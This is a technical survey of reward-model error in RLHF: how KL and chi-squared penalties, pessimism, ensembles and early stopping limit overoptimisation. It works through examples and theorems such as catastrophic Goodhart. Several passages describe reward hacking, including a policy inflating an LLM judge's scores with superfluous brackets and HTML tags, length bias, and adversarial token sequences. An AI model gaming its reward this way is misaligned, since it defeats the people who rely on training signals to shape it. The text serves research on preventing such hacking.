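Reward models accurately score some responses that are far from their training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model only on Reddit posts, then applied it to summaries of news articles. It agreed with human judges 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the judges agreed with one another (66.9%). In *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated video was slightly more accurate outside its training domain than inside it on one task (80.1% compared with 78.5%).

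Large errors can also occur close to the data. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of human judges preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. So a bias toward longer summaries distorted the model's scores even on slightly edited versions of ordinary summaries.

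Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on sharp errors, where the reward model gives very different scores to two similar responses. If the true rewards of two responses can differ by at most 0.5 but their proxy rewards differ by more than 2, the paper's bound implies that each such pair adds at least 0.13 to the reward model's expected loss compared with the true reward's. The bound does not depend on how far the two responses are from the training data.

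The same study measured a frozen reward model's loss on the current policy's responses, using labels from a gold reward model. It then penalised the size of the policy gradient during policy training. This penalty favours regions where small parameter changes barely affect the score. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its starting value, so the policy had moved to responses that the reward model ranked more accurately than π_ref's. This measure has the same weakness as agreement with human judges, because the loss also falls if the response pairs become easier to tell apart.

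"Distance" can also mean several things. Researchers trained small Qwen models on grade-school maths with a language model judge that had the correct answers. Without regularisation, a policy learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Extra brackets barely change what an answer means, but π_ref would rarely produce them, so these responses are far away in KL divergence despite being close in meaning.

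KL divergence alone therefore cannot show whether a reward model is still reliable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends also tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between verifiers, and responses with unusually high rewards but little support from independent checks.

### An error that grows with the square of the distance

The example with the feature z can be solved exactly. In general form, the proxy reward and the true reward are

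r̂ = az and r* = az − (c/2)z², with a and c positive.

The earlier numbers correspond to a = 1 and c = 0.25. The proxy overestimates a response's reward by (c/2)z², so the error is small near π_ref's average and grows with the square of the distance from it.

Under the exponential tilt, the density of z at the fixed point is proportional to

exp(−z²/2) · exp(az/β), and hence to exp(−(z − a/β)²/2).

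This is the normal distribution N(a/β, 1). Training moves the average of z to m = a/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence from π_ref is m²/2, and the gains relative to π_ref are

proxy gain = am,
true gain = am − (c/2)m² = a√(2·KL) − c·KL.

The benefit grows with the square root of the KL divergence, while the harm grows in proportion to it. The harm must eventually win.

| β | Average of z | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | Pairs ranked correctly |
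|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.125 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 | almost none |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 20 | −30 | almost none |

The true gain is largest at m = a/c, which corresponds to β = c. It falls to zero at β = c/2, and below that the policy is worse than π_ref. Neither threshold depends on a, because a steeper proxy reward moves the policy and the best value of z further out by the same factor.

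If training used the true reward, lowering β would be safe. The fixed point would have a mean of a/(β + c), which never exceeds a/c, and its spread would shrink as β fell. At β = 0.05 the true gain would be 2.05 instead of −30. The earlier bound of ε²/(2β) on the loss from a reward error does not apply to the proxy, because the proxy's error, z²/8, has no upper limit.

If training adjusts only m, the gradient of the proxy objective is a − βm, while the gradient of the objective with the true reward is a − cm − βm. The gradient bias is the difference, cm, which is zero at π_ref and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The first update therefore points in exactly the right direction, unlike in the earlier example with three responses.

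Ajalloeian and Stich's condition for a finite error floor still holds for any positive β, because the penalty makes the true gradient grow along with the bias. Far from π_ref, the bias is c/(β + c) times as long as the true gradient. As β shrinks, this ratio approaches 1 and the guaranteed floor rises without limit.

With β = 0 there is no finite fixed point. Every step of size η adds ηa to the average of z, and the true reward eventually falls without limit.

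### When the penalty cannot stop the policy

A straight-line proxy reward has a finite fixed point at any positive β. A proxy reward that curves upwards may not. Let

r̂ = az + (k/2)z², with k > 0,

and keep the same true reward. The density at the fixed point would be proportional to exp(az/β − (1 − k/β)z²/2). If β is greater than k, this is a normal distribution with average a/(β − k) and variance β/(β − k). If β is k or less, the expression does not shrink on both sides, so it cannot be a probability distribution. The policy can then always raise the proxy objective by moving further out.

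The following values are for a = 1, c = 0.25 and k = 0.1.

| β | Average of z | Variance of z | KL (nats) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 1.69 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | 1.67 | 22 | 1.03 |
| 0.125 | 40 | 5 | 801 | −160 |
| 0.1 or less | no fixed point | | | |

The best β is now about 0.35, or roughly c + k, and gives a true gain of 1.95. At β = 0.125, the straight-line proxy left the policy no better or worse than π_ref, but this proxy leaves it far worse. Just above the threshold, a small change in β moves the fixed point a long way.

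This can also happen with a more flexible reward model. A model with a squared term could represent the true reward exactly, so unlimited data would remove the error. But with only 50 ratings and a noise standard deviation of 1, its estimated curvature would have a standard error of about 0.2. The true curvature is −0.25, so about one fit in 25 would give a curvature above +0.1. Chance errors in the data can therefore produce a proxy reward with no fixed point at moderate values of β.

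A real language model's responses have a maximum length, so its policy cannot move outwards forever, and a fixed point exists at every positive β. But if the proxy reward outgrows the penalty over the range the policy can reach, training pushes the policy towards the extreme end of that range.

### How fast the penalty has to grow

As the example illustrates, a fixed point exists only if the penalty outgrows the proxy reward, so that the exponential tilt has a finite sum or integral. Roughly, −β log π_ref has to grow faster than r̂ far from the centre. For a normal π_ref, the penalty grows as βz²/2, which is faster than az at any β, faster than (k/2)z² only if β > k, and slower than z³ at any β. If π_ref has heavier tails than a normal distribution, the penalty grows more slowly, so even a linear proxy reward can outgrow it.

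A fixed point can exist and still be a bad policy, so the second condition concerns the true reward. Suppose a developer lowers β slightly and the KL divergence at the fixed point rises by a small amount d. The average proxy reward then rises by βd, because the proxy gain and the penalty balance at the optimum. The true reward rises by βd minus the growth in the average error. Lowering β therefore helps only while

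growth in average error per nat < β.

This rule holds for any frozen reward model and doesn't require normal distributions. In the straight-line proxy example, the error grows by c per nat, so the threshold is β = c.

Error that grows with distance does not always reverse the gains. If the true reward is (a − b)z, with b between 0 and a, the proxy az is just the true reward rescaled. The average error, bm, still grows as the policy moves, but only by b/m per nat. That is less than β, which equals a/m, so the condition holds at every β.

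The rule also explains why the same KL divergence can be safe in one run and harmful in another. Suppose the example has a second feature w, independent of z and also N(0, 1) under π_ref, which contributes w to both the learned and the true reward. At each β the policy moves equally far in both features, so half of the KL divergence now comes from w, which the reward model scores correctly. The error grows by c/2 per nat, and the best β falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The true gain then peaks at 64 nats instead of 8. At that peak, z contributes nothing to the true gain, w contributes 8, and the reward model misranks almost every pair that differs only in z.

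## How much damage can a KL penalty prevent?

To choose the best KL coefficient, developers need to know how the reward error grows with distance from π_ref, and they rarely do. Without this knowledge, the protection a KL limit can guarantee depends on how often π_ref produces responses with very large errors.

### How far a KL budget can move the error

Suppose the policy has to stay within K nats of π_ref. For any function f of the response, the entropy inequality gives

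E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp f],

where E_ref is the average over π_ref's responses. This follows from the formula for the optimum: with f as the reward and β = 1, no policy's objective exceeds log Ẑ.

Let ē be the average error under π_ref, and assume that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale s. This means that for every number t,

log E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ t²s²/2.

A normally distributed error with standard deviation s meets this condition with equality. Setting f = t(e − ē) for a positive t and dividing by t gives

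E_π[e] − ē ≤ K/t + ts²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, so

E_π[e] − ē ≤ s√(2K).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to derive an upper bound on the gain in true reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of this form for proxy rewards and shows how errors in the proxy reduce the true gain.

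The true gain is the proxy gain minus the shift in the average error, so it is at least

proxy gain − s√(2K).

With s = 0.5, errors can account for at most 1.0 of the proxy gain at 2 nats and at most 2.0 at 8 nats. If the proxy reward is also normal, with standard deviation σ, the best policy within the budget gains σ√(2K) in proxy reward, so its true gain is at least (σ − s)√(2K). If the error varies less than the proxy reward, this bound is positive at every K, and the policy is never worse than π_ref.

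For a penalty instead of a budget, setting t = 1/β gives a true gain of at least

proxy gain − β · KL − s²/(2β).

However, the sub-Gaussian scale s can be much larger than the error's standard deviation. In the earlier example, where π_ref gives a worthless response once in a million times and the proxy overrates it by 3, the error has a standard deviation of 0.003 but s is 0.57. A policy that always gives this response is 13.8 nats from π_ref, so s√(2K) is 3.0, which matches the actual shift. Even a policy within 1 nat of π_ref can give the response 9.5% of the time. A few thousand samples from π_ref would probably not include it, so the s estimated from them would be zero.

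Proxy scores alone do not show how much of the proxy gain is real improvement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the proxy gain at the fixed point is exactly β times the sum of KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π̂), for any distribution of rewards. The formula holds whether the gain comes from better responses or from errors in the proxy.

The guarantee weakens if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. In the one-feature example from the discussion of covariate shift, the error is (c/2)z², whose tail falls off only exponentially. The entropy inequality then limits the shift to c(K + √K), which grows roughly in proportion to K rather than √K. At c = 0.25 and 8 nats, the limit is 2.7, while the actual shift is 2.0. With still heavier tails, the average of exp(t(e − ē)) is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality gives no limit.

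### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no limit exists in this last case. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity for every t > 0.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each such response is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most about

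(c/t) · (−log P_ref(reward > t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose a proxy reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and c = 10.

| Threshold | Probability above it under π_ref | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
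| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

A larger c raises the average reward more, and the KL divergence still approaches zero. If the tail were e⁻ˣ instead, the same construction would raise the average reward by about 10, but the KL divergence would approach 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models by building a distribution over whole responses and showing that a policy choosing one token at a time can reproduce it. If the true reward has light tails, its average must approach its value under π_ref as the KL divergence goes to zero. Policies can therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

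The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will reach them. With a fixed β and a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the objective has no maximum, and Kwa and colleagues expect both the reward and the KL divergence to grow in most runs. Rewards for responses of limited length are always bounded, so the result matters in practice only if those rewards are heavy-tailed up to very large values.

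Clipping the reward rules out the problem but can introduce a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to account for the size of very large gains or losses.

### Reward models usually look light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues examined whether this applies to two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores were close to normally distributed for the smaller model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and for the larger model on 16,000 responses sampled from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

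Sampling can miss rare extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and it measured the tail of the proxy reward rather than the tail of the error.

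More recent work agrees about ordinary prompts but not about attacks. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that widely used open reward models often appear light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. In another experiment, attacking a reward model with chosen tokens produced heavy-tailed scores. A policy under strong optimisation might find such token sequences too.

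### Light tails do not make the penalty sufficient

Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result for error with light tails. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward also has light tails but no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The exponential tilt shows why independence is so powerful. The weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β). If r* and e are independent under π_ref, the first factor changes only the distribution of r* and the second only that of e. The policy therefore ends with the same average true reward as if the proxy were perfect, and the error merely adds to the KL divergence. (For this to work at every β, both tails have to fall faster than any exponential. Otherwise the tilt does not exist once β is small enough.)

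The one-feature example breaks two of the assumptions because its error depends on the same feature as the true reward, and the true reward has a maximum. The maximum alone would do no harm, since a policy trained with an independent normal error would do as well as one trained on the true reward, with a gain approaching 2.125 as β shrinks. The error's dependence on the shared feature makes the true gain fall to −30 at β = 0.05, even though the error is light-tailed.

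A general formula describes the effect of dependence. As 1/β increases, the average true reward at the fixed point changes at the rate

Cov(r*, r̂) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, e),

with both terms measured under the current policy. The true reward falls when the error is so strongly associated with bad responses that the covariance outweighs the variance. No condition on the tails under π_ref prevents this.

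Unbiased errors are not enough either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. About one response in 800 then reaches a proxy reward of 6 through error, compared with one in a billion through true quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards therefore picks almost only responses with true rewards between −1 and 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average as 0. It is actually 1, because within that range better responses still have an advantage, but the true reward does stop improving.)

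Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to reconcile their light-tailed measurements with the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) surveys related cases and finds that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. Applying this comparison requires measuring both tails.

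### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

KL divergence is lenient towards rare responses because it averages the logarithm of π/π_ref. The chi-squared divergence uses the square instead:

χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

This matches the effect of reward errors more closely. As in Tang and colleagues' earlier limit on the average error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ sd_ref(e) · √χ².

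The limit requires only the standard deviation of the error under π_ref, with no assumption about the error's tails. In the example of the one-in-a-million response, a KL budget of 1 nat allowed a policy to give that response with probability 9.5%. That policy's χ² divergence from π_ref is about 9,000. A χ² budget of 1.7 would cap the probability at 0.13%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a guarantee based on ρ, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under π_ref. If σ* and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there, then

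true gain/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

This suggests subtracting σ̂√(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the proxy reward. If a policy makes the right-hand side positive, its true reward has improved. Such a policy may not exist, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

If the proxy reward is normally distributed and its correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee is 0.72 standard deviations, for a policy that optimises the bound itself. For policies produced by the exponential tilt, it guarantees at most 0.48, and no gain beyond a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats. This guarantee is cautious, because if the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would keep growing well past that point.

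In the one-feature example, the error has a standard deviation of 0.177 under π_ref. Using that value as the coefficient on √χ² guarantees a true gain of at least 1.40, and the actual gain is 1.67. The best KL coefficient gives 2.0, but finding it requires knowing how the error grows. The chi-squared coefficient also leaves more room for mistakes. Making it five times smaller raises the true gain to 2.0, whereas making the best KL coefficient five times smaller lowers the gain to −30. Far from π_ref, χ² grows so fast that even a small coefficient stops the policy from moving further away.

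In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best coefficients, it was 16.81 under a KL penalty and 16.94 under a chi-squared penalty. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), so the experiment clearly shows that a penalty helps, but not that chi-squared is better than KL when both use their best coefficients. Chi-squared did tend to work over a wider range of coefficients.

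Their other experiments, which included traffic control and insulin dosing, point to a different weakness of the usual penalty. It compares the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes in actions can add up to very different situations. In the insulin experiment, policies with similar actions led to very different blood glucose levels. Penalising changes in the distribution of situations worked better. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but may not be for an agent that takes many steps.

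#### A guarantee for limited data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation. The method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the training formula with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which amounts to penalising both the chi-squared and KL divergences. With rewards between 0 and R, the fixed point can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as under π_ref, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are 21 and 485 million. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million response appears about 18 times in a million at the fixed point of the combined penalty, and 99.8% of the time under a KL penalty alone.

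Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π. With n comparisons and the right β, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

V · exp(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ)/n), where C = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

N is the number of candidate policies, V bounds the range of their implied rewards, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The trained policy performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. For methods without this protection, the amount of data needed depends on the candidate policy that the data cover worst, even if the data cover the best policy well.

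The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the candidate policies include the optimum of the penalised true objective. The second assumption amounts to assuming that the reward model could represent the true reward. The theorem therefore covers finite-sample error but not built-in error. Its constants are also large, with exp(2R) about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on the true rewards, which are unknown, but a β chosen without knowing them still gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

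*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves the same type of guarantee for a method that uses both ratings and comparisons. It also notes that the two divergences differ little when the policy cannot move far from π_ref. The choice between them matters mainly for policies that make rare responses common.

#### Rényi divergence and best-of-n

Zhang and colleagues generalise the chi-squared penalty with Rényi divergence of order α,

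D_α = [1/(α − 1)] · log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α].

Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α goes to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. The theorem covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, which includes many heavy-tailed rewards. For any α above 1, a finite budget for this divergence then permits only a finite gain in proxy reward, and the limit grows like the budget to the power 1/θ. For the same tails, best-of-n sampling gains at most order (log n)^(1/θ), because it cannot make any response more than n times as likely. The x⁻³ tail in the earlier example, like any power-law tail, falls too slowly for the theorem. With that tail, the gain can still be unlimited at a vanishing budget if α is below 1.5.

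To test this, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to powers as high as 10, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the tails much heavier. Under the KL penalty, the scores of a stronger reward model did not rise steadily with the proxy reward, but the relationship was steadier under higher-order penalties. The theorem limits only the growth of the proxy reward, so a policy could still use all the divergence the penalty allows to exploit errors in that reward.

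### Penalising uncertainty directly

A divergence penalty treats every departure from π_ref alike, whether or not the reward model is accurate there. Pessimism lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain. Suppose one response has 100 ratings with an average of 0.8, while 50 others each have a true reward of 0.5 and a single rating. The noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 50 single ratings will be about 2.7 on average, so an optimiser that ranks responses by average rating picks a worse response. Subtracting three standard errors from each average changes the scores to 0.5 for the response with 100 ratings and about −0.3 for the highest-rated of the other 50.

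Zhu and colleagues analysed this approach for RLHF in 2023. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the usual fit to comparisons recovers a linear reward given enough data. A policy trained on that fit can still fail, they write, but one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover a good policy. According to Huang and colleagues, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, with a factor that depends on coverage and the number of features. The proof requires rewards and policies built from a fixed set of features, so it does not carry over directly to a neural network that learns its own features.

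Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, developed a version of pessimism for neural reward models. They fine-tune the reward model to predict the recorded preferences while giving the responses it selects in best-of-n sampling low scores relative to those of a reference policy. Lowering a high score that the data support makes the predictions worse, so the fine-tuning mainly lowers high scores that the data do not support. They prove that best-of-n with the new reward model performs about as well as best-of-n with any other reward model, provided the data cover the responses the other model selects.

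On summaries of Reddit posts, the pessimistic reward raised the rate at which best-of-n summaries beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO on the same reward, with no KL penalty, also produced good summaries despite moving far from the data. Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty penalizes some policies too little and others too much. Their PPO result supports the claim that it penalizes some too much, since a KL penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking might have ruled out that policy.

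### What an ensemble can and cannot detect

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the last two eliminated overoptimisation, but the average did not when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

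The success of this approach depends on how much of the error the models share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation s₀ and an independent part with standard deviation s₁. The average of k models then has an error with standard deviation

√(s₀² + s₁²/k).

Suppose the error shared by all the reward models and the error specific to each are both normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, errors can then add at most 2.8 to the average reward with one model and 2.2 with five. Adding more models brings this limit closer to 2.0 but never below it. Disagreement between the models depends only on s₁, the standard deviation of the model-specific error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also separates the two kinds of error and, assuming jointly sub-Gaussian errors, derives a limit on how much worse the selected response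 can be than the best candidate. It concludes that disagreement carries no information about an error that all the judges share.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors and suggest why ensembles miss them. In the preference data, preferred summaries and answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the trained policies' outputs were much longer than either. All the reward models had learned similar associations, so they agreed about responses unlike any in their training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

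### When the code computes a different penalty

Many programs compute the wrong gradient for the KL penalty because of how they differentiate an estimate of the KL divergence. The discussion so far has ignored this error, which biases the training gradient even if the reward is perfect.

For a sampled response, let u = log(π/π_ref). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines three common KL estimators, usually called k1, k2 and k3.

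| Estimator | Formula | Is its average the KL divergence? | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | u | Yes | Zero |
| k2 | u²/2 | No | Gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| k3 | exp(−u) − 1 + u | Yes | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

When the parameters change, an average over the policy's responses changes because both the value of u for each response and the probability of sampling that response change. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed sample captures only the change in u. For k1, this leaves the average of ∇log π, which is zero in expectation, so the penalty adds noise to the gradient without restraining the policy. The k2 estimator gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it on a fixed sample gives the correct gradient in expectation.

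The k3 estimator, which GRPO uses, has a different gradient from the intended KL penalty, which leads to the altered fixed point that Vojnovic and Yun derived. Consider two responses, with the log-odds between them as the only parameter. If π_ref gives an overrated response once in a million times and the policy has raised its probability to one half, the gradient of the intended penalty is 3.45, but k3 gives 0.50. If π_ref instead gives the two responses equal probability and the policy has moved to 99.9% on one, the intended gradient is 0.007 and k3 gives 0.499. Compared with the intended penalty, k3 therefore restrains the policy much more when it abandons common responses and much less when it adopts rare ones, where large reward errors are most likely to have gone unnoticed.

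Larger batches do not remove this bias. In small simulations by Tang and Munos, the policy trained with the correct gradient approached the intended optimum as the number of samples grew, while the policy trained with k3 levelled off. They also point out that penalising each token separately usually gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores how a token affects the divergence of later tokens.

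#### Effects on language model training

The correct method on fresh samples is to subtract k1 from the reward without differentiating k1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three alternatives by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on competition maths.

| Estimator and position | Correct average gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|
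| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The correct version also led to better results on maths and on science questions outside the training task. Using k1 in the loss should, on average, behave like training with no penalty, so its instability is notable. With Llama, training was unstable at three of the four coefficients tested.

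A short calculation suggests why k3 in the reward fails. For a single choice, its average gradient is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π). If π_ref is evenly split between two responses and the policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the difference is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Because the sign is negative, the penalty pushes the policy further from π_ref.

Results conflict on whether k3 in the loss is stable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and sudden jumps in the gradient with k3, and smooth training with k2. That experiment applied the estimator to whole sequences, whereas Shah and colleagues applied it to tokens. The results probably differ because exp(−u) can become enormous when u adds up over hundreds of tokens.

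*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This works only if the responses come from the current policy. When they come from an earlier policy, as they often do in large training runs, the gradients of all three estimators are biased, though k2's bias is generally smaller.

### Why recent recipes leave the penalty out

Several recent training recipes have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues, in their work on gradient regularisation, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples for tasks with rule-based rewards. They explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the final result. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, which supports the point about the final result.

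Dropping the KL penalty makes the most sense when the verifier is accurate, because the policy has to move away from π_ref to improve and the penalty only limits that improvement. A pass/fail reward also caps the reward an error can produce, although a trigger like "python" can still cause collapse.

The evidence against the KL penalty is weaker than it looks, because comparisons that use the k1 or k3 estimator in the loss do not show what the intended penalty would do. A run with k1 has no effective KL penalty, and a run with k3 has a different one. Shah and colleagues also found that KL regularisation can stabilise training on responses from older versions of the policy, a benefit unrelated to reward error.

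Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving out the KL penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model judge. They replaced it with their own penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which performed better in their experiments with both kinds of reward. Their theory covers only sharp errors, so it does not show that the method keeps a policy out of a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong.

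## What do the learning rate and early stopping control?

Without a KL penalty, only the limited length of training keeps the policy near π_ref. How far the policy moves depends on the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate η. The learning rate also determines how much random error remains in the final policy. The harm from systematic reward error depends on how far the policy moves, so a lower learning rate prevents it only if the run isn't lengthened to compensate.

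### Noise and distance

The one-feature example from the discussion of covariate shift separates the two effects. The proxy reward is z, the true reward is z − z²/8, and training moves m, the average of z, away from zero. Suppose each update draws one response and uses the average proxy reward as its baseline. The gradient estimate then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, wherever the policy is. Let τ = ηt be the training time after t updates. The expected true gain is

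τ − τ²/8 − ητ/4.

The last term is the cost of noise, and it shrinks with η. The other two depend only on τ.

| Learning rate | Updates to reach τ = 4 | True gain there | Updates to reach τ = 8 | True gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 1.9 | 80 | −0.2 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 1.99 | 800 | −0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 1.999 | 8,000 | −0.002 |

As with the error floor in Ajalloeian and Stich, a smaller step size reduces only the error caused by noise. It delays the peak in true reward and the later loss of all gains, but prevents neither.

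If every run in a learning-rate sweep has the same number of updates, the runs with higher rates go further along the same path. This can make the higher rates look harmful in themselves. With 800 updates, the true gain is 0.72 at η = 0.001, 1.995 at 0.005, −0.02 at 0.01 and −16 at 0.02.

### Stopping time as a KL coefficient

For natural policy gradient with one parameter per response, the path is the set of policies that different KL coefficients would produce. Without a penalty, each update multiplies the probability of a response by exp(η r̂(y)) and rescales. Starting from π_ref, t updates give

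π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(ηt · r̂(y)).

The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). The policy after t updates at learning rate η is identical to this optimum when β = 1/(ηt), so stopping after 50 updates at η = 0.1 gives the same policy as training to convergence with β = 0.2.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the continuous-time version for tasks with many successive actions. At time t, the policy is the exact optimum for a KL coefficient of 1/t, if the KL divergence weights each situation by how often the policy encounters it. Their proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The average reward is linear in these frequencies, so its ordinary gradient is constant. Adding up that gradient over time t gives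 the same equation as maximising the reward minus 1/t times the divergence. They also show that if several policies tie for the highest reward, an unpenalised run converges to the one closest to the starting policy.

In the general one-feature example, with proxy reward az and true reward az − (c/2)z², noise-free training gives m = at in continuous time. The KL divergence is a²t²/2, so it grows with the square of time. The true gain is

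a²t − (c/2)a²t²,

which peaks at t = 1/c and returns to zero at t = 2/c. These times correspond to the earlier thresholds of β = c and β = c/2.

Early stopping therefore cannot reach a better policy than the best KL coefficient would, and choosing when to stop requires the same knowledge of how the error grows. Sometimes no stopping time helps. In the example with responses A, B and C, where the wrong answer has the highest proxy reward, the true reward falls from the first update.

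A run can also combine both methods. With a penalty, let k_t be the number that multiplies r̂ in the exponent after t updates. Each update changes it to

k_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ)k_t + η, and hence k_t = [1 − (1 − ηβ)ᵗ]/β.

This grows like ηt at first and levels off at 1/β. The penalised run passes through the same policies in the same order, but more slowly, and stops at the policy for β. In the one-feature example with a = 1 and c = 0.25, the penalty makes the stopping time less critical. The table shows when the true gain is at least 1.8 (90% of its maximum).

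| β | Gain reaches 1.8 at time | Gain falls below 1.8 at time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.125 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | never |

At β = 0.125, the penalty is too weak to keep a fully trained policy's true gain from being zero, but it doubles the period in which stopping training gives a good result.

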